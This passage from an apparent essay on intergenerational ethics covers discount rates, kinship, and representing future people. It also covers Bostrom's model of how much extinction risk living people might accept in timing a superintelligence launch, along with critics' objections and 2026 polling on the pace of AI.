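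The argument also has the awkward consequence that a next generation with even a few miserable members is worse than none, since misery counts against creating people and happiness never counts in favour. If 1 percent of children will have lives that are not worth living, the happiness of the other 99 percent can't make up for this, so a government would have some reason to welcome universal infertility. Narveson could reply that infertility would harm people who already exist, because they need successors to care for them and carry on their work. For most governments that would be enough to decide against infertility, but only because of the harm to living people.

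### Do weaker ties justify weaker concern?

Many philosophers have thought that a person's date of birth has no moral importance. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, held that, from an impartial point of view, when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. In 1928 Frank Ramsey, whose work underlies the formula *r* = *δ* + *ηg*, called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of the imagination. Parfit thought a mere difference in timing was morally neutral. John Rawls, probably the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the 20th century, agreed. Caney, who also rejects utilitarianism, gives the basic reason, which is that being born later doesn't make anyone less deserving or their needs less pressing.

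Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, replies that we can care more about some people without thinking that others matter less. A man may care most about his wife because of his relationship with her, without believing that everyone else should care most about her too. Similarly, we are closely related to the next generation, our children, nephews and nieces, and slightly less closely to the one after that. Our concern may therefore weaken with each generation, which Mogensen calls discounting for kinship. His title quotes Nicholas Stern, who said this was the only ethical argument for a positive *δ* with any traction.

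If this argument works, it supports letting only the extra concern we have for our relatives fade, rather than discounting everyone at a constant yearly rate. The basic concern we owe to any stranger stays the same, and we shouldn't care less about our remote descendants than about strangers alive today. Suppose a parent gives a stranger a weight of 1 and their own child a weight of 11, and the extra 10 halves with each generation. The table compares this with a constant rate that starts just as steep, about 2 percent a year if generations are 30 years apart.

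| Descendant | Years after the child | Weight if only the extra concern fades | Weight at a constant yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Grandchild | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Fifth generation | 120 | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| Tenth generation | 270 | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| Twentieth generation | 570 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

The constant rate gives a descendant less weight than a stranger by the fifth generation, and by the twentieth a stranger counts about 9,000 times as much as a descendant. Parfit made the more general point that it is hard to see why the fifteenth generation should concern us more than the sixteenth.

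Mogensen accepts this and uses it to test particular rates. A constant 1.5 percent a year, Nordhaus's figure for *δ*, divides the weight of people 500 years from now by about 1,710. Anyone who accepts that should also be willing to put one of their own people ahead of 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests that the weight should probably never fall below 1/500. Even that weight could lead to large demands on people today. If 10 trillion people are going to live, they would together count for as much as 20 billion present people, more than twice the number now alive.

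A known drawback of a discount rate that falls over time is that governments will disagree with their predecessors. Today's government would care almost equally about people in 2300 and people in 2330, so it might set up a fund to be shared fairly between them. The government of 2300 would favour its own generation and want to spend the fund. John Broome regards this kind of policymaking as incoherent. Mogensen answers that different people with different loyalties can want different things without incoherence, as when two neighbours each favour their own children. He is right, but the people of 2330 would still lose out if the government of 2300 spent the fund.

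A more serious limit is that kinship gives us no reason to discount strangers by date. Most citizens of rich countries have no family ties to poor people abroad, now or later. If they have to choose between cutting emissions, which would mainly help later generations in poor countries, and paying for clean water there now, kinship gives them no reason to favour either group. The political scientist Bjørn Lomborg calculated that the money rich countries would spend on meeting the Kyoto climate agreement could provide basic health care, education, water and sanitation for everyone in the developing world. That may be a good reason to choose the water, but it depends on how much good the money does rather than on kinship.

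Mogensen tries to avoid this limit by considering humanity as a whole. He imagines two mothers who together can save exactly two of three drowning people: the son of one, the daughter of the other, and a stranger. Neither mother alone has a reason to prefer saving both children to saving her own child and the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. Similarly, humanity as a group might have a reason to favour the next generation over later ones, since everyone in the next generation will be the child of someone now alive.

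Mogensen leaves open who belongs to this group and whether it can have reasons of its own. The idea suits a world climate treaty better than a national regulator, which decides for one country. A national government also faces Thompson's point that its future citizens may descend from today's foreigners. It could appeal to shared nationality instead of shared ancestry, as Miller might, but people three centuries apart probably don't share much of a public culture.

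Parfit imagined that the American government wants to resume atmospheric nuclear tests and expects the fallout to kill several people. The government may normally put Americans first, but it may not move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. He thought we should treat grave harms to our remote successors in the same way.

Mogensen objects that relationships do affect how wrong it is to harm someone. It may be permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but perhaps not if the one is your own child. This shows that a close tie can strengthen the duty not to harm someone, but not that the duty is weak without one. It would be wrong to push a stranger in front of a trolley to spare your child a broken leg, and a government that buries waste badly to save its voters a little money is closer to that case.

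Mogensen also thinks that partiality is mostly optional. A parent may buy their child an expensive present instead of buying a cheap one and donating the difference to poor children, but they don't have to. If partiality towards the present generation is optional too, a government would also do nothing wrong by counting later people almost equally. How much to favour present people, within the permitted limits, would be a political choice.

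### How much may voters refuse to pay?

Some economists defend pure time preference because, without it, a small benefit that continues for thousands of years may outweigh any sacrifice today. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on certain assumptions, a society with no pure time preference should save at least two-thirds of its income, which he considered an unacceptable burden on living people.

Parfit thought that anyone worried that present people would have to sacrifice too much should limit that sacrifice instead of discounting. Suppose we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, and both would require the same sacrifice. The worry would then be irrelevant to the choice, but discounting could still lead us to prevent the minor one.

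Parfit also rejected the argument that a democracy must discount the future because its voters do. He separated the question of whether a community may care less about the future from the question of whether its government should overrule it. Most voters might want an aggressive war and not care about the foreigners it would kill, but that wouldn't make them right. Parfit deliberately left aside whether a government should overrule its voters, which is the question a government faces.

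In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a policy that treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. Such a policy could justify almost any sacrifice by living people for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government might pay scientists high salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents never mix with the outside world. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. People might also have to do without new cures. Shulman and Thornley call this policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it.

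In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose that governments use ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They calculate that this already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes, counting only the benefits to living Americans. For goods that mainly help later generations, they think governments should spend as much as living people are willing to pay out of moral concern. Their main example is a refuge where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, which would save hardly anyone now alive. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shulman and Thornley argue that people who care a lot about the distant future should try to persuade others to pay more, and should not push governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

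American agencies have counted moral concern of this kind. The Justice Department argued that rules on access for disabled people would be worthwhile even if people who don't use wheelchairs each valued them at only pennies. It also estimated what the public would pay to prevent rape when it wrote rules to reduce rape in prisons.

A standard objection to counting altruism is that it leads to double counting. If I care about my neighbours, I care about their tax bills as well as their benefits, so the two may cancel out. Shulman and Thornley point out that the objection doesn't apply to refuges, because future people won't pay for them.

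They also argue that the compromise gives up little safety, since governments would take the most effective measures first and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered germ starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research that halves the first chance removes half a percentage point of risk. An early warning system that halves the second chance then removes only a quarter of a point. The argument is plausible for measures that work on the same danger, but less convincing for refuges, which are meant for cases where everything else has failed.

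Toby Ord criticised the argument when the chapter appeared on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, under the title *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*. He thought "democratically infeasible" would be a better description. He argued that voters elect representatives to act on their ideals as well as their interests, and that we often admire leaders who see something before the public does, as with the ending of slavery. He also pointed out that governments often adopt inefficient safety rules, such as one that costs $10 million and saves a tenth of a life on average, without anyone calling them undemocratic.

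The authors replied that they don't object to campaigning for future people. They think it is wrong, as well as impractical, for a government to go far beyond what living people are willing to pay, when the excess is large both in proportion and in total. This objection would exclude the underground colonies but not a small, wasteful safety rule.

Ord's other complaint was that hardly anyone supports the policy the authors reject. A person can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still accept limits on what a government may force people to give up. His own book suggests that the world might eventually spend 1 percent of its income on protecting its future, which is not a heavy burden. The authors agreed that many arguments for protecting the future don't demand excessive sacrifice, but they objected that officials can't use these arguments to work out how much risk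 a project must remove for each billion dollars it costs. This is a fair point, but willingness to pay doesn't give a very firm answer either. In the experiments by Schubert and colleagues, the reminder about the long term changed many people's answers, so the amount people would pay may depend heavily on how officials ask.

More seriously, this proposal makes the protection of future people depend on how generous living people happen to be. Thompson had already objected to theories that make concern for later generations depend on this, and argued that representatives must also be able to justify their actions to those generations. How serious the problem is depends on what the government is doing. Refuges are a benefit, and it seems reasonable for taxpayers to decide how large a gift to make, but buried waste that poisons people is a harm. An agency that values a life at $10 million and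 discounts at 2 percent a year counts a death in 300 years as about $26,000, unless it assumes that the value of a life will rise. Any spending above that amount to prevent the death would depend on the goodwill of living voters.

Ord's example of slavery fits this distinction. Enslaved people were owed their freedom, regardless of how much voters would pay for it. Voters' willingness to pay is a sensible limit on how much a government spends to bring about a long future for humanity, but not on its duty to avoid injuring the people who will live in that future.

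### Can anyone represent the unborn?

One response is to give future people their own say in today's decisions. The all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, seems to require this, since today's decisions on energy or waste will affect future people more than they will affect many living voters. But the non-identity problem makes it hard to say who those future people are, because the same decisions also influence who will be born.

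Suppose a parliament reserves seats for representatives of the people of 2300 and then votes on Parfit's two energy policies, one safe and one risky. Different people will exist depending on which policy wins. Anyone who would exist only under the risky policy, and would be glad to be alive, has a reason to support it even if it will eventually kill them. A faithful representative of that group would have to vote for the risky policy despite the catastrophe it would cause.

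Thompson finds the same difficulty in theories that base justice on a fair agreement. Future people can't be parties to the agreement if they won't exist once it is made. Rawls struggled with this when he asked how much each generation should save. In his first version, people choose principles without knowing which generation they belong to. They can't change what earlier generations saved, so self-interest gives them no reason to save beyond what they want for their children and grandchildren. Rawls later required them to choose a rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Thompson thinks this could be a good starting point, but the rule would have to avoid referring to particular individuals. That is hard to combine with the usual idea of a representative, who acts on behalf of constituents.

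It is also unclear whether representation can extend over such long periods. In *The Semi-Future Democracy*, Santos Campos (2024) suggests testing ideas about future people by asking whether they sound right when applied to us, since we are the future people of the past. For example, we can ask whether medieval lords governed us, or whether dictators represented us when they spoke about their nation's future. His students tend to agree that we have duties to future people, but they often disagree when he asks them questions like these. That makes sense, because a person can owe something to people without representing them.

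Some theorists have nevertheless proposed legislative seats for representatives of future people. Andrew Dobson proposed that members of environmental groups elect these representatives. Kristian Ekeli proposed giving every citizen a second vote for candidates who would represent future people and, once elected, could delay legislation. Thompson objects that Dobson's plan gives some citizens two votes and others one, and that environmental groups disagree among themselves. Ekeli's plan avoids the inequality, but the government would have to decide which parties are sincerely devoted to the future. Under both plans, the representatives would still answer to living voters.

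Thompson's alternative is to protect future people's power to decide instead of guessing what they would decide. Living citizens act as trustees of the democratic process and must leave their successors at least as much capacity for collective decision-making as they have. He adapts this condition from John Locke, who held that people may take land as property if they leave "enough and as good" for others. A more demanding version would require each generation to increase its successors' control as far as it can without reducing its own.

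This avoids the non-identity problem because the duty concerns whoever lives later. We don't know whether citizens in 2300 will want national parks or a different voting system, which is a good reason to protect their ability to choose. They may want a different kind of democracy, and Thompson thinks we should leave that open to them too.

Thompson suggests giving the job of trustee to an independent commission or an assembly of ordinary citizens. The assembly would be less expert but have a better claim to resemble the people it represents, and he was impressed by one in British Columbia, where randomly chosen citizens spent months mastering electoral systems. The trustees could make a government publish a "posterity impact statement" for any action that would reduce later citizens' control. The government would have to show that the action was necessary to carry out the will of living citizens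 and that no less restrictive method was available at reasonable cost. The trustees could also suspend an action until a court had reviewed it. Thompson offers these powers as speculation.

Trusteeship places few limits on decisions that a later majority can reverse. Future citizens can repeal a bad tax, and they can pay down a debt unless it is so large that it leaves them no real choices. Whether an irreversible decision breaches the trust depends on whether it leaves people less able to govern themselves. Building an airport over a beautiful valley doesn't, and neither does burying most kinds of waste, so any objection to these must rest on other grounds. A government would breach its trust if it made a law that no later majority could repeal, let the climate deteriorate until states collapsed, or gave permanent power to a dictator or a machine. Thompson's test doesn't ban such acts outright,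 but a government would find it very hard to show that it had no less restrictive option, because it could usually wait.

Thompson's argument applies awkwardly to extinction. He asks living people to protect the democratic process over time, and the process would end if everyone died or became infertile. But he assumes that there will be future citizens, and he wants the process protected because they should have a say in the laws that bind them. If nobody is born, there are no future citizens to be bound by laws they had no say in. A generation that freely chose to be the last would leave nobody with less power than it had.

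## What each standard implies for the timing of superintelligence

The five standards disagree most about extinction, which superintelligence could cause. Superintelligence could also let people now alive live far longer. A government that counted only living people might therefore accept a risk that would be indefensible if it also counted later generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom calculated how much risk would be worth taking for the sake of living people, and how long they should wait for that risk to fall.

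### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will. He prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He expects that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

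His simplest model has only two options, launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, people now alive have an average of about 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the probability of failure, launching gives people more expected years of life if

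(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

The threshold is this high because 1,400 years of life is so much to gain. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent. If life were also twice as good after the launch, it would be 67 percent. So even the existing-people standard implies that anyone who doubts superintelligence would defeat ageing should accept much less risk.

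### How long to wait

A government could also delay the launch while researchers make it safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes that during each year of delay, the risk falls by a fixed percentage and 2.5 percent of people die.

Suppose the risk is now 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18 percent, and with 1,400 years of life at stake, that two-point drop gives each person an average gain of 28 years. But 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and each of them loses an 80 percent chance of 1,400 years, which is also 28 years when averaged over everyone. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the best delay is only about eight months.

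More generally, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 for a fall of 10 percent a year). With progress of 10 percent a year, *p*\* is about 19 percent. With progress of 50 percent a year it is 3 percent, and with progress of only 1 percent a year it is 69 percent.

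Someone who counts only living people has reason to accept more danger when safety research is going slowly, because most of those people will be dead before the launch is much safer.

Bostrom then changes the value he assigns to a year of life. The table gives the best delay in four cases. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
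|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | none | 14.3 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | none | 27.1 years |
| Extra years are worth less the more one has | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

The discount in the second row is pure time preference. It reduces the present value of 40 expected years to about 18 years, and of 1,400 expected years to about 33. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching therefore falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. Pure time preference usually leads governments to neglect the future, but here it makes people more careful, because they place little value on the distant centuries they could gain and so accept less risk to their current lives.

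A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If life becomes twice as good, the 44 percent threshold rises to 72 percent. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

The last row allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He uses a curve from health economics on which doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept the same bet with a 60 percent chance of winning. Many people would probably refuse that too, so the curve may understate how cautious people are.

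### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once an AI capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again later, as they run out of tractable problems.

In one of his scenarios, this AI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. It then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and slowly after that. If the risk is 50 percent today, the best pause after the AI exists is 1.3 years, which covers the whole period of fast progress.

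If the government could also speed up development, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip the first five years and keep the pause. The risk at launch would then be about 26 percent instead of 20. Bostrom summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly towards the capability, then be ready to slow down before using it fully. Skipping those five years makes sense if only living people count, because about 12 percent of them would die while waiting. If later generations count, it means accepting six more percentage points of extinction risk to save five years.

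The best length of the pause also depends on safety test results and progress in medicine. Bostrom models a series of tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. In his model, the best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures. If doctors could slow ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die during the pause, and the best pause could be many years longer.

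Bostrom warns that his analysis does not, by itself, support any particular policy. Nobody controls the launch date, and a badly designed pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, move the work to less careful developers or the military, or become a permanent ban. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He also says that the best timeline overall depends on other important factors, including the impersonal standard, which he set aside for future work that "might never get done".

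### Counting what living people want for humanity

Bostrom's model leaves out what living people want to happen after they die, which the preference-inclusive standard counts. His simplest calculation is easy to extend, though the results are only an illustration, because nobody knows the right numbers. Suppose each living person values humanity's survival as much as *k* extra years of their own life, and humanity will survive if nobody launches. Never launching is then worth 40 + *k* years to each person, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × (1,400 + *k*). Launching is better if

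*x* < 1,360 / (1,400 + *k*).

The table also shows the best delay, based on the same idea, for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. This assumes that people care about humanity's survival whether or not they live to see it.

| Value of humanity's survival to each person (*k*) | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
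| 0 years | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 40 years | 94% | 9.6 years | 18% |
| 1,000 years | 57% | 15 years | 10% |
| 10,000 years | 12% | 35 years | 1.3% |

When *k* is 40, people care as much about humanity's survival as about the rest of their own lives. Even this much concern barely changes the answer, because the life they could gain is 35 times longer than the life they would give up.

But this result assumes that the thousandth extra year is worth as much as the next one. On Bostrom's curve of diminishing value, someone who cares equally about humanity's survival and their own remaining life should accept a risk of up to 87 percent rather than 94. If they discount later years at 3 percent, they should accept only up to 28 percent. Ordinary concern for humanity can therefore make a large difference to the acceptable risk if people don't put much value on living for centuries.

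The surveys on extinction don't measure *k*. Most of the people Schubert and colleagues questioned did not judge extinction uniquely bad unless prompted to think about the future, which suggests that *k* is small for many people. People who would give up most of a 1,400-year life to keep humanity going have a much larger *k*.

The illustration also assumes that humanity is safe without superintelligence. If humanity would otherwise die out with probability *e*, and a successful launch removes that danger, the threshold becomes (1,360 + *ek*) / (1,400 + *k*). With *k* at 10,000 and *e* at 20 percent, it rises from 12 to 29 percent. As *k* grows, the threshold approaches *e*, so people who care about humanity's survival above everything else should launch only if launching is less dangerous than not launching.

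### From everyone alive to one country's citizens

Bostrom said societies decide on a far narrower basis than his paper does. But if the risks and gains are shared equally, counting fewer people doesn't change the threshold. Every American, like every Nigerian, would exchange about 40 years of life for a chance of 1,400, so multiplying both sides of the inequality by 340 million instead of 8 billion doesn't change which is larger.

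Whether a standard counts only citizens or everyone alive starts to matter when the gains are unequal. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves this outside his paper's scope. Suppose a successful launch gave Americans 1,400 years to live but everyone else only 60. Americans would gain from launching at any risk below 97 percent. The average for everyone alive would be about 117 years, so the existing-people standard would allow a risk of only about 66 percent. At any risk between those figures, the launch would benefit Americans but harm living people as a whole.

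A race between countries can have the same effect even at much lower risks. Imagine two equally large countries, where the winner's citizens get 1,400 years and the loser's get 60. The leader can launch now at a 20 percent risk of extinction. Or it can wait a year and cut its own risk to 10 percent, but with a one in four chance that its rival launches first at a 20 percent risk. Ignoring deaths during the year, launching now gives the leader's citizens an average of 1,120 years, and waiting gives them 957. On the living-citizens standard, the leader should launch now. But waiting would lower the overall risk of extinction from 20 percent to 12.5 percent, and if humanity survives, one country's citizens get the 1,400 years whichever country launches first. On the existing-people standard, the leader should therefore wait.

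Shulman and Thornley add that countries and companies will disagree about how dangerous a launch is. Other things equal, those that most underestimate the danger are the most likely to launch first. The actual risk in a race may therefore be higher than most competitors would have accepted.

Ages also differ between countries and individuals. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that people with 10 years left to live should wait about four months, and people with 60 years left about 13 years. The real gap is probably larger, because the formula assumes a constant yearly risk of death, and young people are unlikely to die soon. Bostrom expects old, sick and poor people to prefer an earlier launch. He concludes that a government that prioritizes the worst off should launch sooner than one that weighs everyone's gains equally.

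### When later generations count

More than two decades earlier, Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion on the impersonal standard. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that reducing the risk of extinction by a single percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than 10 million years. He reasoned that every delay wastes resources that could support an enormous number of people. But because those resources will last for billions of years, a delay of 10 million years loses less than 1 percent of them, while extinction loses everything.

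Waiting is also risky by this standard, because something else could destroy humanity first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cites a simple 2021 model by Binder of this tradeoff. In this model, it is best to keep waiting as long as a year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

As a rough guide, Toby Ord puts the risk that humanity will permanently lose its potential over the next century at about 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 percent from nuclear war. Together, these come to about 0.03 percent a year. The next table compares Binder's rule with Bostrom's basic model for a launch that now carries a 50 percent risk.

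| Yearly fall in risk | Existing-people standard | Impersonal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Wait 9 years, launch at 19% risk | Wait about 49 years, launch at 0.3% risk |
| 1 percent | Launch now at 50% risk | Wait about 280 years, launch at 3% risk |

On these figures, slow progress in safety research is a reason to stop waiting if only living people count, but a reason to wait much longer if everyone who could live counts, because even a long delay leaves plenty of time to benefit. The figures aren't forecasts, since nobody can keep safety research progressing at a fixed rate for 280 years or expect other dangers to stay the same.

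The expected-population standard is harder to apply because extinction changes how many people will live. Since it doesn't treat missing generations as a loss, they give no reason to lower Bostrom's 97 percent threshold. The standard does give a strong reason to worry about a launch that leaves humanity alive but badly off, for example under a permanent dictatorship. Bostrom's model leaves out this danger because its only two outcomes are a much longer life and immediate death.

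### Objections to the model

Kulveit thought that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* ignored people's wishes for their children, their wish for the world not to end, and their wish to live in a world they understand. He also found the surgery comparison misleading because the patient's own preferences play no part in deciding whether to operate.

Bostrom replied that concern for ageing parents offsets concern for children, and that the world is already a mystery to most people and AI might help them understand it. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis. He also said that one can work out the consequences of a patient's operation without deciding who should choose it.

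The parameter *k* measures the wish that Bostrom left for later. If *k* is large, it could change his answer more than most of the refinements he included.

Bostrom defended the existing-people standard as one part of a more complex view, not as his overall view. His main critic thought it too implausible even for that, and asked what it would have implied for earlier generations. On the simplest model, people with 40 years left to live should have risked everyone's death for a 4 percent chance of living 1,400 years. Had earlier generations taken bets like that, we would almost certainly not be here. A strict defender could answer that our never existing would have been no loss to anyone alive then, but few people will find that reassuring.

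Another objection builds on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of failure can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter pointed out that the simplest model then treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as killing 97 percent of people for certain to extend the lives of the other 3 percent. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, but the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because the certain killing leaves survivors who can have children. The commenter concluded that we should reject both.

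The problem remains in the models with a delay. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in the basic version is after about nine years, when the risk has fallen to 32 percent. The equivalent plan would kill almost a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

Bostrom answered that he meant to show only that launching would increase life expectancy under his assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing a random group of people may be worse than allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. A surgeon may offer 100 patients an operation with a 32 percent risk of death, but may not kill 32 of them to cure the others. So killing people can be monstrous without launching being equally bad. But the surgeon's offer is acceptable largely because each patient can refuse it.

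Haggstrom makes consent central. He thinks that requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He also guesses that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, imposing the gamble on them for their own good would be paternalistic.

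A majority vote would make a launch much more legitimate, but people who voted no would face the same risk without having consented to it, as a surgery patient does. The vote would also leave out people not yet conceived. Bostrom thinks the decision will probably come out of processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so it is useful to know which way to push it.

Haggstrom and Kulveit both worry that people will use the paper to justify racing ahead and fall back on its disclaimers when challenged. Bostrom accepted that this was plausible. The risk seems real, because "swift to harbor" is much easier to remember than the paper's assumption that nobody born later counts.

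### Why the same people can want more safety and accept more risk

Shulman and Thornley's case for spending far more on preventing catastrophes also rests on the interests of living people. They consider a ten-year American programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring waterways for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and work on AI safety. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion, of which up to $10 billion might go to AI safety and governance.

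They use the value of a statistical life to compare this with the lives it would save. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million to save one life on average. Researchers can estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what people spend on products such as bike helmets and how much extra pay they get for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a low estimate of about $7 million.

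Shulman and Thornley assume the programme would take 0.1 percentage points off the risk that a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people during the decade. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, so the benefit to them is about $517 billion, which is still well above the cost.

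The weakest part of the calculation is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. With the other numbers unchanged, the programme would need to reduce the risk by at least 0.08 points for its benefits to living Americans to match its cost. But most of the other numbers are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost with that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate.

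This is consistent with Bostrom. Living people have a lot to lose from a failed launch and a lot to gain from a successful one, and safety spending makes success more likely without delaying the launch. Suppose Americans have decided to launch at a risk of 20 percent and could lower it to 19.9 percent. On Bostrom's assumptions, with later years discounted at 3 percent, the reduction is worth about 0.033 years of life to each of them. At $100,000 for a year of healthy life, a figure Shulman and Thornley also use, that comes to about $3,300 a person, or $1.1 trillion for the whole country. So even people who would accept a 20 percent risk should be willing to pay that much to lower it by a tenth of a percentage point.

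The interests of people alive today conflict with safety only when safety takes time, because some of them die while they wait. The value of a statistical life can't settle how long to wait, since it measures what people pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would accept $1,180 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not accept $2.4 million for a 20 percent risk, although the payment per unit of risk is the same. Bostrom avoids this problem by comparing years of life with each other instead of with money, but his method is only as reliable as his assumptions about how much people value those years.

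Safety spending is also the decision most affected by whether a government counts foreigners. The United States would pay for the whole programme, but most of the lives saved would be abroad. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it would cost the United States more than it was worth to Americans, but if a group of countries shared the cost, each would gain more than it paid.

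## The reasons voters and governments give for speeding or slowing AI

The standards recommend very different launch dates, but people's choices about the pace of AI are only limited evidence of which standard they use. In September 2026 most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down, and most worried that AI could threaten human survival. But people can fear extinction simply because they would die in it. Governments mostly talk about their own country's position, which fits the living-citizens standard but has other explanations.

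### How to infer a standard from a decision

To identify the standard behind a decision, it helps to look at whom the decision-makers say will gain or lose, what they measure, and which harms they leave out. Suppose a minister approves a faster AI launch so that the country's hospitals will have new drugs by 2035. The minister names citizens as the people who gain, measures lives saved over a decade, and leaves out any risk to foreigners and later generations. The omissions are often the best evidence, because politicians can say they care about future generations without giving up anything for them.

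We also need to know what the decision-makers believe. Haggstrom guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. For someone with 40 years left, a 1 percent risk of immediate death reduces life expectancy by about five months. A person who cared only about their own lifespan would therefore accept the risk unless they expected to gain less than about five months or strongly disliked gambling with their life. Anyone else who refuses must care about something more, such as humanity's survival or having a say in the decision, but we can't tell which of these reasons applies from the refusal alone.

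We learn more from how a decision changes when the forecast changes, as with the buried waste. A government that slows AI after learning that it threatens everyone may be protecting only its own citizens. One that slows AI after learning that the danger falls mainly on other countries probably gives foreigners some weight, unless it fears retaliation.

### How many people want AI to slow down

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. Most of the rest were happy with the pace. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54 percent of Republicans also said "too quickly".

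Earlier in September, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. Yet the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast had hardly changed since February, when Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63 percent. The comparison is rough, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents weren't sure, while almost everyone in the September poll chose one of the three speeds. Still, if fear of extinction were the main reason people wanted a slower pace, the September warnings should probably have raised the share more.

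How many people say they fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In March, when YouGov asked about a technology causing the end of the human race, only 41 percent were concerned. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken around the start of June, in which 27 percent thought human extinction because of AI was likely. Some of the difference may reflect the September warnings. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could reasonably be "concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival without thinking extinction is likely.

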